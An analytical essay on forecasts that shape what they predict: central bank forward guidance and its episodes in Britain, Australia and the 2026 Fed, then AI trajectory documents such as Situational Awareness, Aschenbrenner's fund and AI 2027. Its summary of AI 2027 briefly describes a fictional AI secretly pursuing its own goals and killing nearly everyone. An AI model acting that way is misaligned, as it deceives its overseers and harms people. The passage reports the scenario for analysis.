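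Guidance matters most when a central bank has few other tools left. In 2012, the Federal Reserve's policy rate was near zero and could hardly go lower, but the bank could still lower long-term rates by convincing people that the short rate would stay near zero for longer than they had thought. A Federal Reserve speech that year described guidance as one of two unconventional tools for speeding up the recovery, along with buying bonds.

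### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

In August 2011 the Federal Reserve said that economic conditions were likely to warrant an exceptionally low interest rate at least through mid-2013. Before the announcement, two forecasters might both have expected the first rate rise within a year and economic growth of 2.5 percent. The first might conclude that the Fed knows something bad about the economy and lower her growth forecast to 2 percent. The second might conclude that credit will stay cheap even if the economy recovers and raise his to 3 percent. They would then agree that rates will stay low but no longer agree about growth.

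Jeffrey Campbell and three colleagues at the Chicago Fed named the two kinds of statement in 2012. *Delphic guidance*, named after the oracle at Delphi, is only a forecast of what the bank will do, given how it expects the economy to develop. *Odyssean guidance* commits the bank to a course of action, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The 2011 sentence was worded as Delphic guidance. In September 2012 the Fed moved closer to a commitment by saying that it expected to keep policy loose "for a considerable time after the economic recovery strengthens".

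A commitment stimulates the economy more because it promises low rates in good times as well as bad, but it is also harder to believe. Investors know from the start that the bank will want to raise rates once the economy has recovered and inflation is rising. Keeping the promise may allow too much inflation, and breaking it will make people slower to believe the next one. Central banks have mostly avoided the problem by not committing themselves. Sutherland's *Forward Guidance and Expectation Formation* examined eight central banks over thirty years and found that only half had ever made such commitments, known as Odyssean guidance. Sutherland classified statements by what the bank intended, whereas most researchers have classified them by how markets understood them.

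### Measured effects on forecasters and households

Sutherland's study also gives the broadest estimate of how far guidance moves expectations. He classified changes in guidance from 1990 to 2020 by hand, according to whether they pointed towards higher or lower rates, and compared them with monthly surveys of forecasts by economists at banks and research firms in twelve countries. He matched each announcement with a survey taken after it, and allowed for bond purchases, actual rate changes and each forecaster's changing view of the economy.

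On average, forecasters moved their one-year-ahead rate forecasts in the intended direction by about 0.05 percentage points, which is $200 a year in interest on a $400,000 loan. Sutherland calls the effect surprisingly small, since a change in guidance can imply several rate moves of 0.25 percentage points each. Forecasters may not pay much attention, may not believe the bank, or may have seen the change coming. The estimate is close to what other researchers have found from market prices in the minutes or hours around announcements. His few examples of Odyssean guidance had a much larger effect. He found no meaningful difference between guidance that gave a date, a condition or neither.

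Some central banks also publish a projected path for their own interest rate, as New Zealand's has done since the 1990s. Jain and Sutherland (2020), in *How Do Central Bank Projections and Forward Guidance Influence Private-Sector Forecasts?*, studied 23 countries to see whether these projections made private forecasts more accurate or brought them closer together. Published rate paths did neither, and may have increased disagreement about rates. Verbal guidance reduced both disagreement and error in interest rate forecasts, but had less effect on forecasts of growth and inflation.

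The result may be disappointing partly because the paths have often been wrong. In February 2022 Sweden's central bank published a path with no rate rise until the second half of 2024, but it raised its rate in April 2022. Banks also choose when to start publishing, and may do so when the outlook is confusing. Jain and Sutherland tried to control for this with measures of economic and financial volatility.

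The weaker effect on growth forecasts is consistent with some forecasters reading guidance as Delphic and others as Odyssean. Philippe Andrade and colleagues found direct evidence of this split in the United States, in a 2019 paper that Jain and Sutherland summarise. When the Fed gave dates, disagreement about short-term rates fell to a historic low, yet some of the same forecasters raised their forecasts for the economy while others lowered theirs. This is a serious problem for a bank trying to encourage spending, because the guidance gives pessimists a reason to spend less. The bank could not detect the split from interest rate forecasts alone.

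In *Speaking of Inflation*, a working paper from Norway's central bank, Granziera, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tested whether speeches by Fed officials help to explain the inflation expectations of professional forecasters and American households. They collected about 5,100 speeches from 1995 to 2024, picked out the 79,055 sentences about inflation or prices, removed those about the past, and scored the rest by whether they described inflation as rising or falling. They then compared the monthly total of these scores with each group's expectations for the next year, allowing for economic data that might drive both the speeches and the expectations.

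Fifty additional mentions of rising inflation in a month raised households' inflation expectations by 0.09 percentage points and professionals' by 0.08. A warning about inflation can therefore be slightly self-fulfilling, if people who expect higher prices then ask for higher wages. But when the officials giving the warning had a record of caring more about inflation than unemployment, professionals lowered their expectations, presumably because they thought a rate rise was coming. Households did not lower theirs. They seem to have heard the Delphic part of the message, that prices were rising, but missed what it implied about the Fed's response. The paper's measure of commitment is indirect, since an official who often mentions inflation hasn't promised anything, but the difference between the two groups is plausible.

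All these studies measure changes in what people expect. Two episodes, in Britain and Australia, involve what people did.

### The Bank of England's unemployment threshold

On 7 August 2013, soon after Mark Carney became governor, the Bank of England said it would not consider raising its interest rate above 0.5 percent, at least until unemployment fell to 7 percent. It would drop the guidance earlier if it expected inflation of 2.5 percent or more in 18 to 24 months, if people began to lose faith in the inflation target, or if low rates endangered the financial system. Unemployment was then 7.8 percent, and the Bank's forecast implied that reaching 7 percent would take about three years.

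Unemployment took about six months to fall to the Bank of England's threshold. Figures published in January 2014 put it at 7.1 percent, and by April it was 6.9 percent. The Bank had already replaced the threshold in February with a looser statement that it would look at many measures of spare capacity and that any rises in interest rates would be gradual.

Most of the error in the Bank's three-year forecast came from productivity. The Bank had expected companies to get more work out of their existing staff as the economy recovered, but they hired more people instead. Guidance of this kind also tends to shorten the period it covers, because firms that believe credit will stay cheap hire sooner and unemployment falls sooner. The forecast could have been self-defeating in this way, which the Bank would have welcomed, but the timing does not fit. Changes in interest rates usually take a year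 or more to affect employment, and investors had begun to bet within weeks that the rise would come well before 2016.

The Bank technically kept its word, because it did not raise its rate before unemployment reached 7 percent. It cut the rate in 2016 and did not raise it until November 2017. Carney had said repeatedly that the threshold was not a trigger. But he also said in June 2014 that a rise could come sooner than markets expected, and a member of Parliament compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend". A borrower who mistook the threshold for a trigger might have paid extra for a fixed rate in early 2014, almost four years before the Bank raised its rate.

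### Australia and the year 2024

The Reserve Bank of Australia made the more damaging mistake in February 2021, when its rate was 0.1 percent. It said that it would not raise the rate until inflation was sustainably within its target range of 2 to 3 percent, and that it did not expect this before 2024.

It had also backed the date by buying government bonds to keep the yield on three-year debt at about 0.1 percent, and by lending to commercial banks for three years at the same rate. Fixed mortgage rates became extremely low, often below 2 percent. By mid-2021 nearly half of new housing loans had fixed rates, and by early 2022 fixed-rate loans made up almost 40 percent of all housing debt, about twice the share before the pandemic. House prices rose by more than 20 percent in 2021, so people who bought that year often took on very large loans.

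Inflation then rose much faster than the bank had expected. At the end of October 2021, investors sold the bonds whose price the bank was supporting. The bank stopped defending its yield target and formally dropped it a few days later. It raised its interest rate on 3 May 2022, and by November 2023 the rate was 4.35 percent. A borrower with a variable-rate loan of 500,000 Australian dollars was then paying roughly 21,000 dollars more in interest a year. Borrowers who had fixed their rates were protected for two or three years, after which many moved to the higher rates all at once.

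In November 2022 the governor, Philip Lowe, told a Senate committee that he was sorry if people had acted on what the bank said and now regretted it. In its own review of the guidance, published the same month, the bank concluded that the guidance had supported the economy at a dangerous time by keeping borrowing costs down, but that the public had focused far more on the date than on the conditions. It also found that its board had given too little thought to the possibility that the economy would do better than forecast. The bank said that its future guidance would usually be qualitative, and that sometimes it would give none.

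The date's effect on borrowing is harder to measure. Even without it, the bank's bond purchases and cheap loans would have lowered mortgage rates, and fixed rates under 2 percent would have attracted borrowers. The statement probably mattered most to people who took variable-rate loans, because their repayments would rise if it proved wrong. Many later said they had relied on it. Such recollections are less reliable than records from the time, but probably few of these borrowers ignored the statement completely.

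Any borrowing and spending that the guidance encouraged added to inflation and made interest rates rise sooner. That effect must have been modest, since inflation rose in nearly every rich country, whatever its central bank had said.

In both countries the bank stuck to its condition but was wrong about how soon the economy would meet it. Australian inflation was 5.1 percent by May 2022, so the bank had kept its commitment not to raise rates before inflation reached its target. People complained about the date it had forecast, because mortgages run for a set number of years and hardly anyone can plan a household budget around a condition like sustainable inflation.

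### The reflection problem

Guidance can also reduce what the bank learns from market prices. Central banks study these prices because thousands of investors trade on what they know about particular industries or regions. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin have warned that prices lose this information if investors stop using their own knowledge and concentrate on guessing what the bank will do. The bank then can't use prices to check its forecast, because they reflect that same forecast.

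Suppose a central bank's own analysis suggests that interest rates should be 3 percent in two years, while investors' combined knowledge points to 4 percent. If investors give the bank's published forecast a weight of 80 percent and their own knowledge 20 percent, market prices imply a rate of 3.2 percent. The bank is reassured that the market nearly agrees with it. If it gives its own analysis and the market rate equal weight, it raises its forecast only to 3.1 percent. Investors respond to the new forecast, and after further adjustments the bank's forecast settles at about 3.17 percent and the market rate at about 3.33 percent. If the bank had known what investors thought independently of its forecast, and had given their view equal weight, it would have chosen 3.5 percent.

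A bank that knew the weights could recover the hidden 4 from the price of 3.2. But a disturbance of 0.1 points in the market price, perhaps from a pension fund selling bonds for its own reasons, would throw that estimate off by 0.5 points. This error grows as investors trust the bank more, so the bank can learn less from them.

Investors may rationally give the bank's announcements more weight than they deserve. A trader makes money by predicting what other traders will pay, and an announcement they have all read is the best guide to what the others think. Morris and Shin showed in 2002 that more accurate public information could therefore leave society worse off. Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that in their model this requires private information to be more than eight times as precise as public information, which is unlikely when the central bank has hundreds of economists. His reply weakens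 the general case for central banks staying silent, but it does less to answer the worry about market prices, where the harm comes from investors trusting a bank that may be right most of the time.

The evidence that this happens is mostly indirect. Levy (2019) described an "unhealthy relationship" in which markets look to the Fed for guidance while the Fed chooses its words with markets' reaction in mind. By contrast, Sutherland found that forecasters predicting interest rates relied entirely on their own forecasts for inflation and growth and gave no weight to the central bank's. That is mildly reassuring, although economists answering a survey may behave differently from traders with money at stake.

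Shin now faces this problem himself as governor of the Bank of Korea, which began publishing a chart of its policymakers' rate projections in 2026. *BoK to review use of dot plot it debuted this year* (Thomson, 2026) reports that Shin is looking for a "sweet spot" in guidance and will review the chart, though not before 2027.

### Bernanke's review of the Bank of England

The Bank of England had built a version of the reflection problem into its forecasts. It normally assumed that its interest rate would follow the path implied by market prices, which reflected investors' guesses about what the Bank would do. If the resulting forecast showed inflation ending up below the 2 percent target, readers were supposed to infer that the Bank thought investors expected too many rate rises.

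In November 2022 investors expected the Bank of England's interest rate to peak at about 5.25 percent. The Bank forecast that inflation would fall well below target within three years if rates followed that path, and said the peak would probably be lower than investors expected. The rate reached 5.25 percent in August 2023. A homeowner who had delayed fixing her mortgage rate because of the Bank's statement would have done better to rely on market expectations, which in this case evidently still reflected information that did not come from the Bank.

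After British inflation rose above 11 percent, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His report, published in April 2024, found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other forecasters had done about as badly over the same period. Some of the Bank's software was out of date, and its staff spent so much time updating the central forecast that they had little left to consider what could go wrong with it.

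Bernanke made twelve recommendations, including that the Bank give its central forecast less prominence, drop the fan charts it had used since the 1990s to show uncertainty, and publish alternative scenarios next to the forecast. He left open whether it should also publish a path for its own rate, which he considered a much bigger step. The Bank accepted the recommendations, and in May 2025 it published one scenario in which demand was weaker and inflation fell faster, and another in which inflation lasted longer.

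A scenario can show readers how the bank would react rather than what it expects. If the bank says it would raise rates by an extra half a percentage point if energy prices rose by a third, a company that expects higher energy prices can plan for higher borrowing costs, and the bank hasn't named a date for raising rates that it may later regret. Market prices should also become more informative, because investors have to forecast energy prices themselves. The benefit depends on the scenarios including the bank's own response, and a committee of nine may not agree on one. The scenarios must also cover what eventually happens, and Australia's central bank could have published several in early 2021 and still left out inflation of 5 percent.

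### The Federal Reserve in 2026

The Federal Reserve has gone in a different direction since Kevin Warsh became chair in May 2026. Since 2012, it has published the *dot plot* four times a year, a chart that shows each policymaker's interest-rate projection as an anonymous dot. On 17 June, after Warsh's first meeting as chair, the chart had 18 dots for 19 policymakers. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, reports that Warsh encouraged colleagues to submit projections as usual but offered none himself. He described his colleagues' projections as easily revised. His decision was in keeping with his long-held objections to the exercise in its present form. He argues that such guidance ties policymakers to a path even when the economic data change.

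Warsh also gave no guidance in his press conference, as Campbell noted in *'We have a task force for that'* (2026). The minutes showed the committee united behind changes to what it says after meetings, according to Kitco News' *FOMC minutes show a Fed united on rates and communications* (2026). The Fed has since shortened its written statements and cut reporters' question time from about 45 minutes to 30, as the Chinese news agency 财联社 reported in *美联储重磅改革落地* (2026). The October statement said only that more information would help the committee decide what to do (Dow Jones, *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, 2026).

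These changes came before a formal review had produced results. In July Warsh named outsiders to lead five task forces. Mervyn King, the former Brazilian central bank president Arminio Fraga and Peter Fisher of the University of Washington would lead the one on communications. Warsh hoped for recommendations by the end of the year. The most important recommendations would probably need his colleagues' approval, according to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review* (2026). Warsh told a conference in Portugal that the dot plot would survive at least in the short term, in remarks quoted by 杨 in *美联储主席沃什重磅出手*.

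The latest change is to the meeting calendar. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (28 October 2026), Warsh announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 would deal only with long-term strategy, with no vote on the interest rate and no statement expected. He expected two such meetings in 2028, leaving six to set rates. He said the change was needed to allow time to think about big questions.

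#### Effects on markets so far

Nobody has yet measured how the lack of guidance from the chair has affected markets, but investors still seem to have anticipated the September rate rise. In June, nine of the 18 projections in the Fed's dot plot showed higher rates by the end of the year, and investors already thought a rise by September was likely. The Fed raised its rate in September to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for that month, investors had put high odds on a quarter-point rise beforehand. The official who briefs the committee on markets attributed the change in their expectations partly to the committee's own communications and partly to inflation data.

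Yields on government bonds lasting two to ten years rose by about 35 basis points between the July and September meetings. The minutes also list strong economic data, political tensions, uncertainty about the Treasury's plans to buy back its debt, and heavy borrowing to build AI infrastructure, so it would be a mistake to blame the rise on the new silence. A better test would compare how far short-term yields jumped in the first few minutes after each rate decision, before and after Warsh took over. If investors now know less in advance, the jumps should be bigger. But there were only four decisions from June to October, and oil prices were moving sharply for other reasons.

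#### The argument over saying less

Some critics of the dot plot favour openness. Kohn (2016), a former vice chair of the Fed, called it a form of date-based guidance that led policymakers and observers to discuss the timing of rate moves at least as much as the conditions for them. Bernanke (2025) objected that it forces the Fed to give guidance even when it would rather not, and that it draws attention to the median and away from other possible outcomes. He would keep a modified version and add a staff forecast, with the reasoning behind it. Jain and Sutherland's results also suggest that investors would lose little if the Fed stopped publishing the dots.

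The Fed's silence does more harm when it meets less often. Moving a quarter point at a time, the Fed can raise rates by at most two points a year with eight meetings, and by one and a half with six. If inflation rises quickly, it will need larger moves or emergency meetings. Gerlach (2026), in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*, considers the change minor but expects it to make moves larger and markets more volatile. William English, a former head of the Fed's monetary affairs division, argued that "the longer the gap, the more communication does matter", as quoted in Raw Story's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026). In the same article, Kohn argued that if the Fed does not voice its worries, markets can't adjust to them in advance, and the Fed has to do more of the work itself with abrupt moves. This fits King's argument about Maradona, which depends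 on the defenders expecting a swerve.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a bank can stop predicting its rate and still explain how it would respond to inflation or unemployment. Money and Banking's *Warsh's communications dilemma* recommends roughly that, with the Fed disclosing more about how it reacts to events and less about everything else. Warsh has supported more disclosure in the past. In 2014 he reviewed the transparency of the Bank of England, which accepted his recommendations and agreed to publish fuller records of its policy meetings. Those reforms mostly concerned explaining decisions already made. So far at the Fed, he has cut back on predictions without adding much explanation, so investors have to infer how the Fed would react from a handful of decisions.

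Warsh also can't stop his colleagues from speaking. Campbell (2026), in *Warsh's push to pare back Fed communications has real limits*, found that officials other than the chair have spoken increasingly often over the past few decades. Granziera and colleagues found that households' inflation expectations responded to speeches by the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks, probably because local news covers them, but not to speeches by the chair, the vice chair or the head of the New York Fed. If that still holds, the chair saying less will mostly affect professional investors, and the public will keep hearing about inflation from officials who can't commit the Fed to anything.

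## AI trajectory documents and what followed them

The Federal Reserve sets the interest rate that its officials forecast, but AI forecasters control almost nothing they describe. Their trajectory documents can change the course of AI only by persuading others, such as the people who own data centers or run government agencies. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) circulated among investors and officials, and he started a hedge fund based on the same argument. The American vice president read *AI 2027* (April 2025), by a small nonprofit. Citrini Research, which sells analysis to investors, published a memo about an AI-driven economic crisis on a Sunday in February 2026, and shares in several companies it named fell sharply the next day.

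### What *Situational Awareness* forecast

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He says the real reason was a memo he wrote criticising the company's security. Two months later, in *Situational Awareness*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence, would arrive by 2027.

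He reached that date by extending trends. The computing power used to train the best models was growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding a further gain of about the same size. Together, the two trends gave about a tenfold gain each year, or about 10,000-fold over the four years after GPT-4 came out in 2023. He expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out long tasks. He argued that GPT-2 had roughly the abilities of a preschooler and GPT-4 those of a smart high-school student, and that another four years should therefore bring another jump of that size.

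The later steps in the argument depend less on measured trends. Hundreds of millions of AI systems doing research would make a decade of algorithmic progress, a factor of 100,000 at the recent pace, in a year or less. Companies would spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centers and power stations. The United States would be racing China for a decisive military advantage, and by 2027 or 2028 its government would have some kind of AGI project.

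Aschenbrenner both expected and wanted the government to take over AGI development. Most energy agencies at least try to separate their forecasts from their recommendations. An official who believes Aschenbrenner's forecast has a reason to start preparing for the takeover, and the preparations make it more likely.

Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into...*, compares Aschenbrenner's essays with the "Long Telegram" of 1946, in which the diplomat George Kennan alerted Washington to the Soviet threat. Aschenbrenner was writing for governments and investors who he thought had no idea what was coming. A specialist in AI governance told Goldman that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading labs and that Aschenbrenner's achievement was to package them well. A forecast mostly affects people whose expectations it changes, so the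 place to look for any effect is among officials and fund managers, not AI researchers.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

Goldman reports that policymakers and national security officials in Washington passed the essays around, and Ivanka Trump praised them on social media. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson read them, he thought that some general would see them and decide that they required action.

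In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended something close to what Aschenbrenner wanted. Its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the commission's top recommendation, although its 793-page report hardly mentioned AGI elsewhere and gave no evidence that China was racing to build it. Axios (2025) was still interviewing commissioners about the idea the following February.

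The main evidence for a connection is that the two proposals resemble each other and appeared five months apart. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* guessed that Ivanka Trump's repost might have mattered more than anything the commission did. That is possible, but nobody in the discussion had evidence of who had persuaded whom. A commissioner's notes, or drafts of the recommendation from before and after June 2024, would be better evidence.

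Washington seems to have been heading this way already. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its plan for American technological leadership in May 2024, a month before the essays. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy* compares the two and concludes that Aschenbrenner was probably influential, but that fairly mainstream policy discussions were moving in a similar direction without him. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure a national project, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years and credits Aschenbrenner with taking it mainstream. Its authors had been working on the problem for twelve months by then, so they must have started around when the essays came out.

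When Aschenbrenner's advice conflicted with what companies and the government wanted, they ignored it. He asked rhetorically whether anyone would have put the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 scorecard of his forecasts, notes that Stargate UAE, a data center complex with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, was under construction there. The scorecard finds his technical forecasts mostly on track and his political ones mostly not. He was right that companies would turn to natural gas for power, and Meta later ordered ten gas plants for a single site. But gas was the quickest large source of power available, and the utilities' own data center forecasts gave them plenty of reason to build.

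President Trump borrowed the comparison in his November 2025 order creating the Genesis Mission, likening the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission gives scientists AI tools and government data, and leaves building AGI to private companies. The essays probably made a national AGI project easier to discuss in Washington, but there is little sign that they led to one.

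Aaronson worries instead that politicians who want to speed up AI whatever the consequences will quote the essays, whether or not Aschenbrenner agrees with them. The essays also contain long warnings about security and losing control of AI systems, but a reader who wants only the argument for beating China can leave those out.

### A hedge fund built on the forecast

Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in people believing his essays. In August 2024 Lawfare pointed out that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the essays' argument. *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), an analysis of the fund's regulatory filings, names its anchor investors as Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

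Sholto Douglas, a friend of Aschenbrenner's at Anthropic, told Goldman that the fund was a way for Aschenbrenner to earn credibility by betting on his own views. A forecaster who does this can lose money by being wrong. But he can also profit from persuading people, without waiting for AGI, because shares rise as soon as enough other people expect it. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x".

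Large American investment managers have to report their US-listed holdings every quarter on Form 13F. The form leaves out short sales, foreign shares and private companies. The 2025 figures below come from Goldman, and those for March 2026 come from *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). The September holdings and November estimates come from two Hedgeweek articles, *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* and *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, respectively.

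| Date | Size and main holdings |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | about $459 million in options to buy Intel shares |
| October 2025 | more than $1.5 billion under management; known stakes included Intel, Broadcom, the power company Vistra and the former bitcoin miner Core Scientific |
| 31 March 2026 | $13.68 billion in reported positions, including $8.46 billion in put options on AI chip companies |
| 30 September 2026 | more than $440 million in the AI cloud company SharonAI, with smaller stakes in CleanSpark, IREN, Bitdeer and Fermi |
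| November 2026 | more than $10 billion under management, including an estimated $5 billion in Anthropic |

A put option pays off if a share price falls. The filing lists each option at the value of the shares it covers, which is usually far more than the option costs, so the total for March 2026 overstates the money invested. Still, anyone who took the essays as advice to buy chip shares would by then have held the opposite position to their author's puts. The filing doesn't show whether the puts were a bet against chip companies or insurance for the fund's other holdings.

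The best example of the fund's influence on other investors is from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model and AI shares fell. Aschenbrenner's fund bought. According to Goldman, a major technology fund reportedly decided not to sell after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine." The account is secondhand, but it describes a specific decision that relied on the forecaster, and the timing fits. Goldman's article also includes praise from Graham Duncan, who has invested in the fund and advises it.

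Aschenbrenner's fund had borrowed heavily, and in July 2026 AI shares fell. Suppose a fund has $10 billion of its own and borrows $20 billion to hold $30 billion of shares. If prices fall by 20 percent, its capital shrinks to $4 billion. To return to three dollars of shares per dollar of capital, it has to sell $12 billion of shares, half of what it has left, and the sale pushes prices down further. Aschenbrenner's banks demanded more collateral, and he sold most of his fund's public shares to Ken Griffin's hedge fund, Citadel. Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* compared the episode with the collapse of the investment firm Archegos in 2021. Hedgeweek's figures for the fund's size before the crisis range from just over $20 billion to a peak of $45 billion, perhaps because some include borrowed money.

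Other firms lost money too. Jane Street, one of the world's largest trading firms, lost roughly $15 billion that month as the fund's troubles lowered share prices, a person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2026). The SEC has since subpoenaed banks for information about the fund's trading, according to another Fortune report (2026), though a subpoena doesn't mean that anyone did anything wrong.

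Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund was still up 88.5 percent for the year at the end of September. That implies investors' money had grown more than fivefold in the first half. By November Aschenbrenner was discussing borrowing again and raising new funds in 2027.

We can't tell from any of this whether his forecast of AGI was right. A fund with too much debt can fail even if its forecast comes true, and a rising share price shows only that other people have become more optimistic.

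The fund's money may have helped bring the forecast about. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Goldman that at this size, the fund was "meaningfully providing capital". But when the fund buys shares on the stock market, the cash goes to the previous owner. The company benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price lets it raise more money from any new shares it sells. The effect must have been negligible for giants such as Broadcom. It could have been substantial for SharonAI, where $440 million was a lot of money, but the company would also have been badly exposed if the fund had to sell. SharonAI's shares fell 58 percent in October, and the filings don't show whether the fund still held them.

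### *AI 2027* and its readers

*AI 2027* tells its story month by month. An imaginary American company, OpenBrain, builds AI that can write software better than any human, then uses it to speed up AI research. Chinese spies steal one of the models. Later in 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system is secretly pursuing its own goals, and a small committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee carries on because it fears China, and by 2030 the AI has killed nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and keeps control of the AI, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

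*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI over safety concerns. He was known for a 2021 blog post predicting what AI would look like in 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says Kokotajlo got almost everything right, with exceptions such as the date when the United States restricted chip exports to China.

*AI-2027* is hard to classify. It is a scenario because it details one future among many, but it was also presented as a best guess, which makes it something like a forecast. A footnote acknowledges that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but denies that *AI-2027* does this, saying "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". The forecast was meant to be self-defeating, as were the Mont Fleur group's three gloomy stories about South Africa. *SE Gyges'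 response to AI-2027* reproduces the footnote in an exchange between a critic and a defender of the scenario.

Its authors had less to gain financially than Aschenbrenner. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, is a nonprofit, and Kokotajlo had been prepared to give up valuable OpenAI shares to be free to criticise the company. They did stand to gain attention, donations and influence over policy. SE Gyges argues that leaving OpenAI over safety shows only that Kokotajlo disagreed with the company about something serious. He may still share most of its assumptions about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, and those assumptions help OpenAI raise money.

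About a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast. The best-documented reader in government is Vice President JD Vance. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Later that month he interviewed Vance, who said he had read the paper. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know and wondered what would happen if America paused and China did not.

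The exchange is good evidence that *AI 2027* reached somebody with power, and few forecasts have such evidence. It also suggests that Vance did not take from the scenario what its authors hoped. He had told a summit in Paris in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, that nobody would win the AI future by worrying about safety. He evidently didn't get the idea of a race from the scenario, and it doesn't seem to have changed his mind.

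### Does a story about a race encourage one?

Critics say both documents help to start a race with China by telling governments they are in one. The former effective altruism strategist told Goldman that many people in the movement were annoyed with Aschenbrenner because the narrative of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Others have made the same complaint about *AI 2027*, because its plot depends on Chinese espionage and American fear of losing.

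Two governments can start an AI race that neither wants. Suppose the American and Chinese governments would both prefer to develop AI slowly, but each would rather race than be left behind. Each will therefore race if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that the other is racing. American officials put that chance at 30 percent. Then they read a convincing account of China's efforts, raise their estimate to 50 percent and start a crash programme. Chinese officials see the programme and raise their own estimate. Each government now has good evidence that the other is racing, and the account that started the race looks accurate, as the rumour did in Merton's example of a bank run.

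A document can also change the threshold. If officials believe that a race is likely to end with both countries losing control of their AI systems, they may want to be 70 percent sure, rather than 50 percent, that the other side is racing before they join in. *AI 2027* pushes readers both toward and away from racing, since it depicts Chinese competition vividly but ends the race in disaster for everyone. *Situational Awareness* also warns about disaster, but it lowers the threshold by putting much more emphasis on the advantage of winning. The objection therefore applies more strongly to *Situational Awareness*. How well it applies to *AI 2027* depends on which part of the story readers remember, and Vance's answer suggests that he remembered the competition.

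The AI Futures Project has replied partly by spelling out what it does recommend. Its *Early US policy priorities for AGI* recommends that the US government learn more about what AI companies are doing and prepare to coordinate with adversaries. The proposals include a select committee on AGI in Congress, a registry of AI chips, and equipment that would let the chips in data centers run models but not train new ones. These measures would make a race easier to stop, because each side could check what the other was doing. But an official who knows only the scenario won't have seen them.

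If authors who expect governments to race for AGI are right, leaving China out of their scenarios would have made those scenarios less accurate and less useful to anyone trying to prevent the race. But evidence about Chinese intentions was thin in 2024 and 2025, and many people who followed the subject thought China was not yet racing. A confident account can do the most damage when evidence is thin, because readers have little else to go on.

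Nobody has shown that either document caused a race. American limits on chip exports to China date from October 2022, before either document appeared, and companies such as OpenAI and Google had strong commercial reasons to compete whatever China did. Only Chinese government records could show how officials there read American calls for a Manhattan Project, and those records are unlikely to become public soon.

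### How readers took the changed dates

*AI 2027* was never a unanimous forecast of AGI in 2027. Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and a footnote in the scenario said that the team's median dates were somewhat later than the story's. *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, a review from early 2026, reports Kokotajlo's estimate of about an even chance that 2027 would end without even the superhuman programmer that the plot depends on.

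A scenario needs specific dates, and AI 2027 took its title from roughly the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, which is not the same as the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2027, 18 percent that it arrives in 2027, 13 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, and smaller chances for each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chances don't add up to half until the end of 2029, so the forecaster should expect that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2027.

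In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was now "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. The group published a new model at the end of December, and most of its authors moved their dates later again. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* presented this as Kokotajlo rolling back his timeline for doom, with AI able to program autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027. That makes the change look bigger than it was, because it compares the date in the scenario with the middle of the new range. Kokotajlo's own estimate moved by about two years, from a median of about 2028 at publication to "around 2030".

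eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* took the later dates as good news. It also reported that Kokotajlo had always said the scenario was one possible future, not a prophecy. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, was less forgiving. He objected that if you call something *AI 2027* and decide within months that you mean 2030, you should change more than a footnote.

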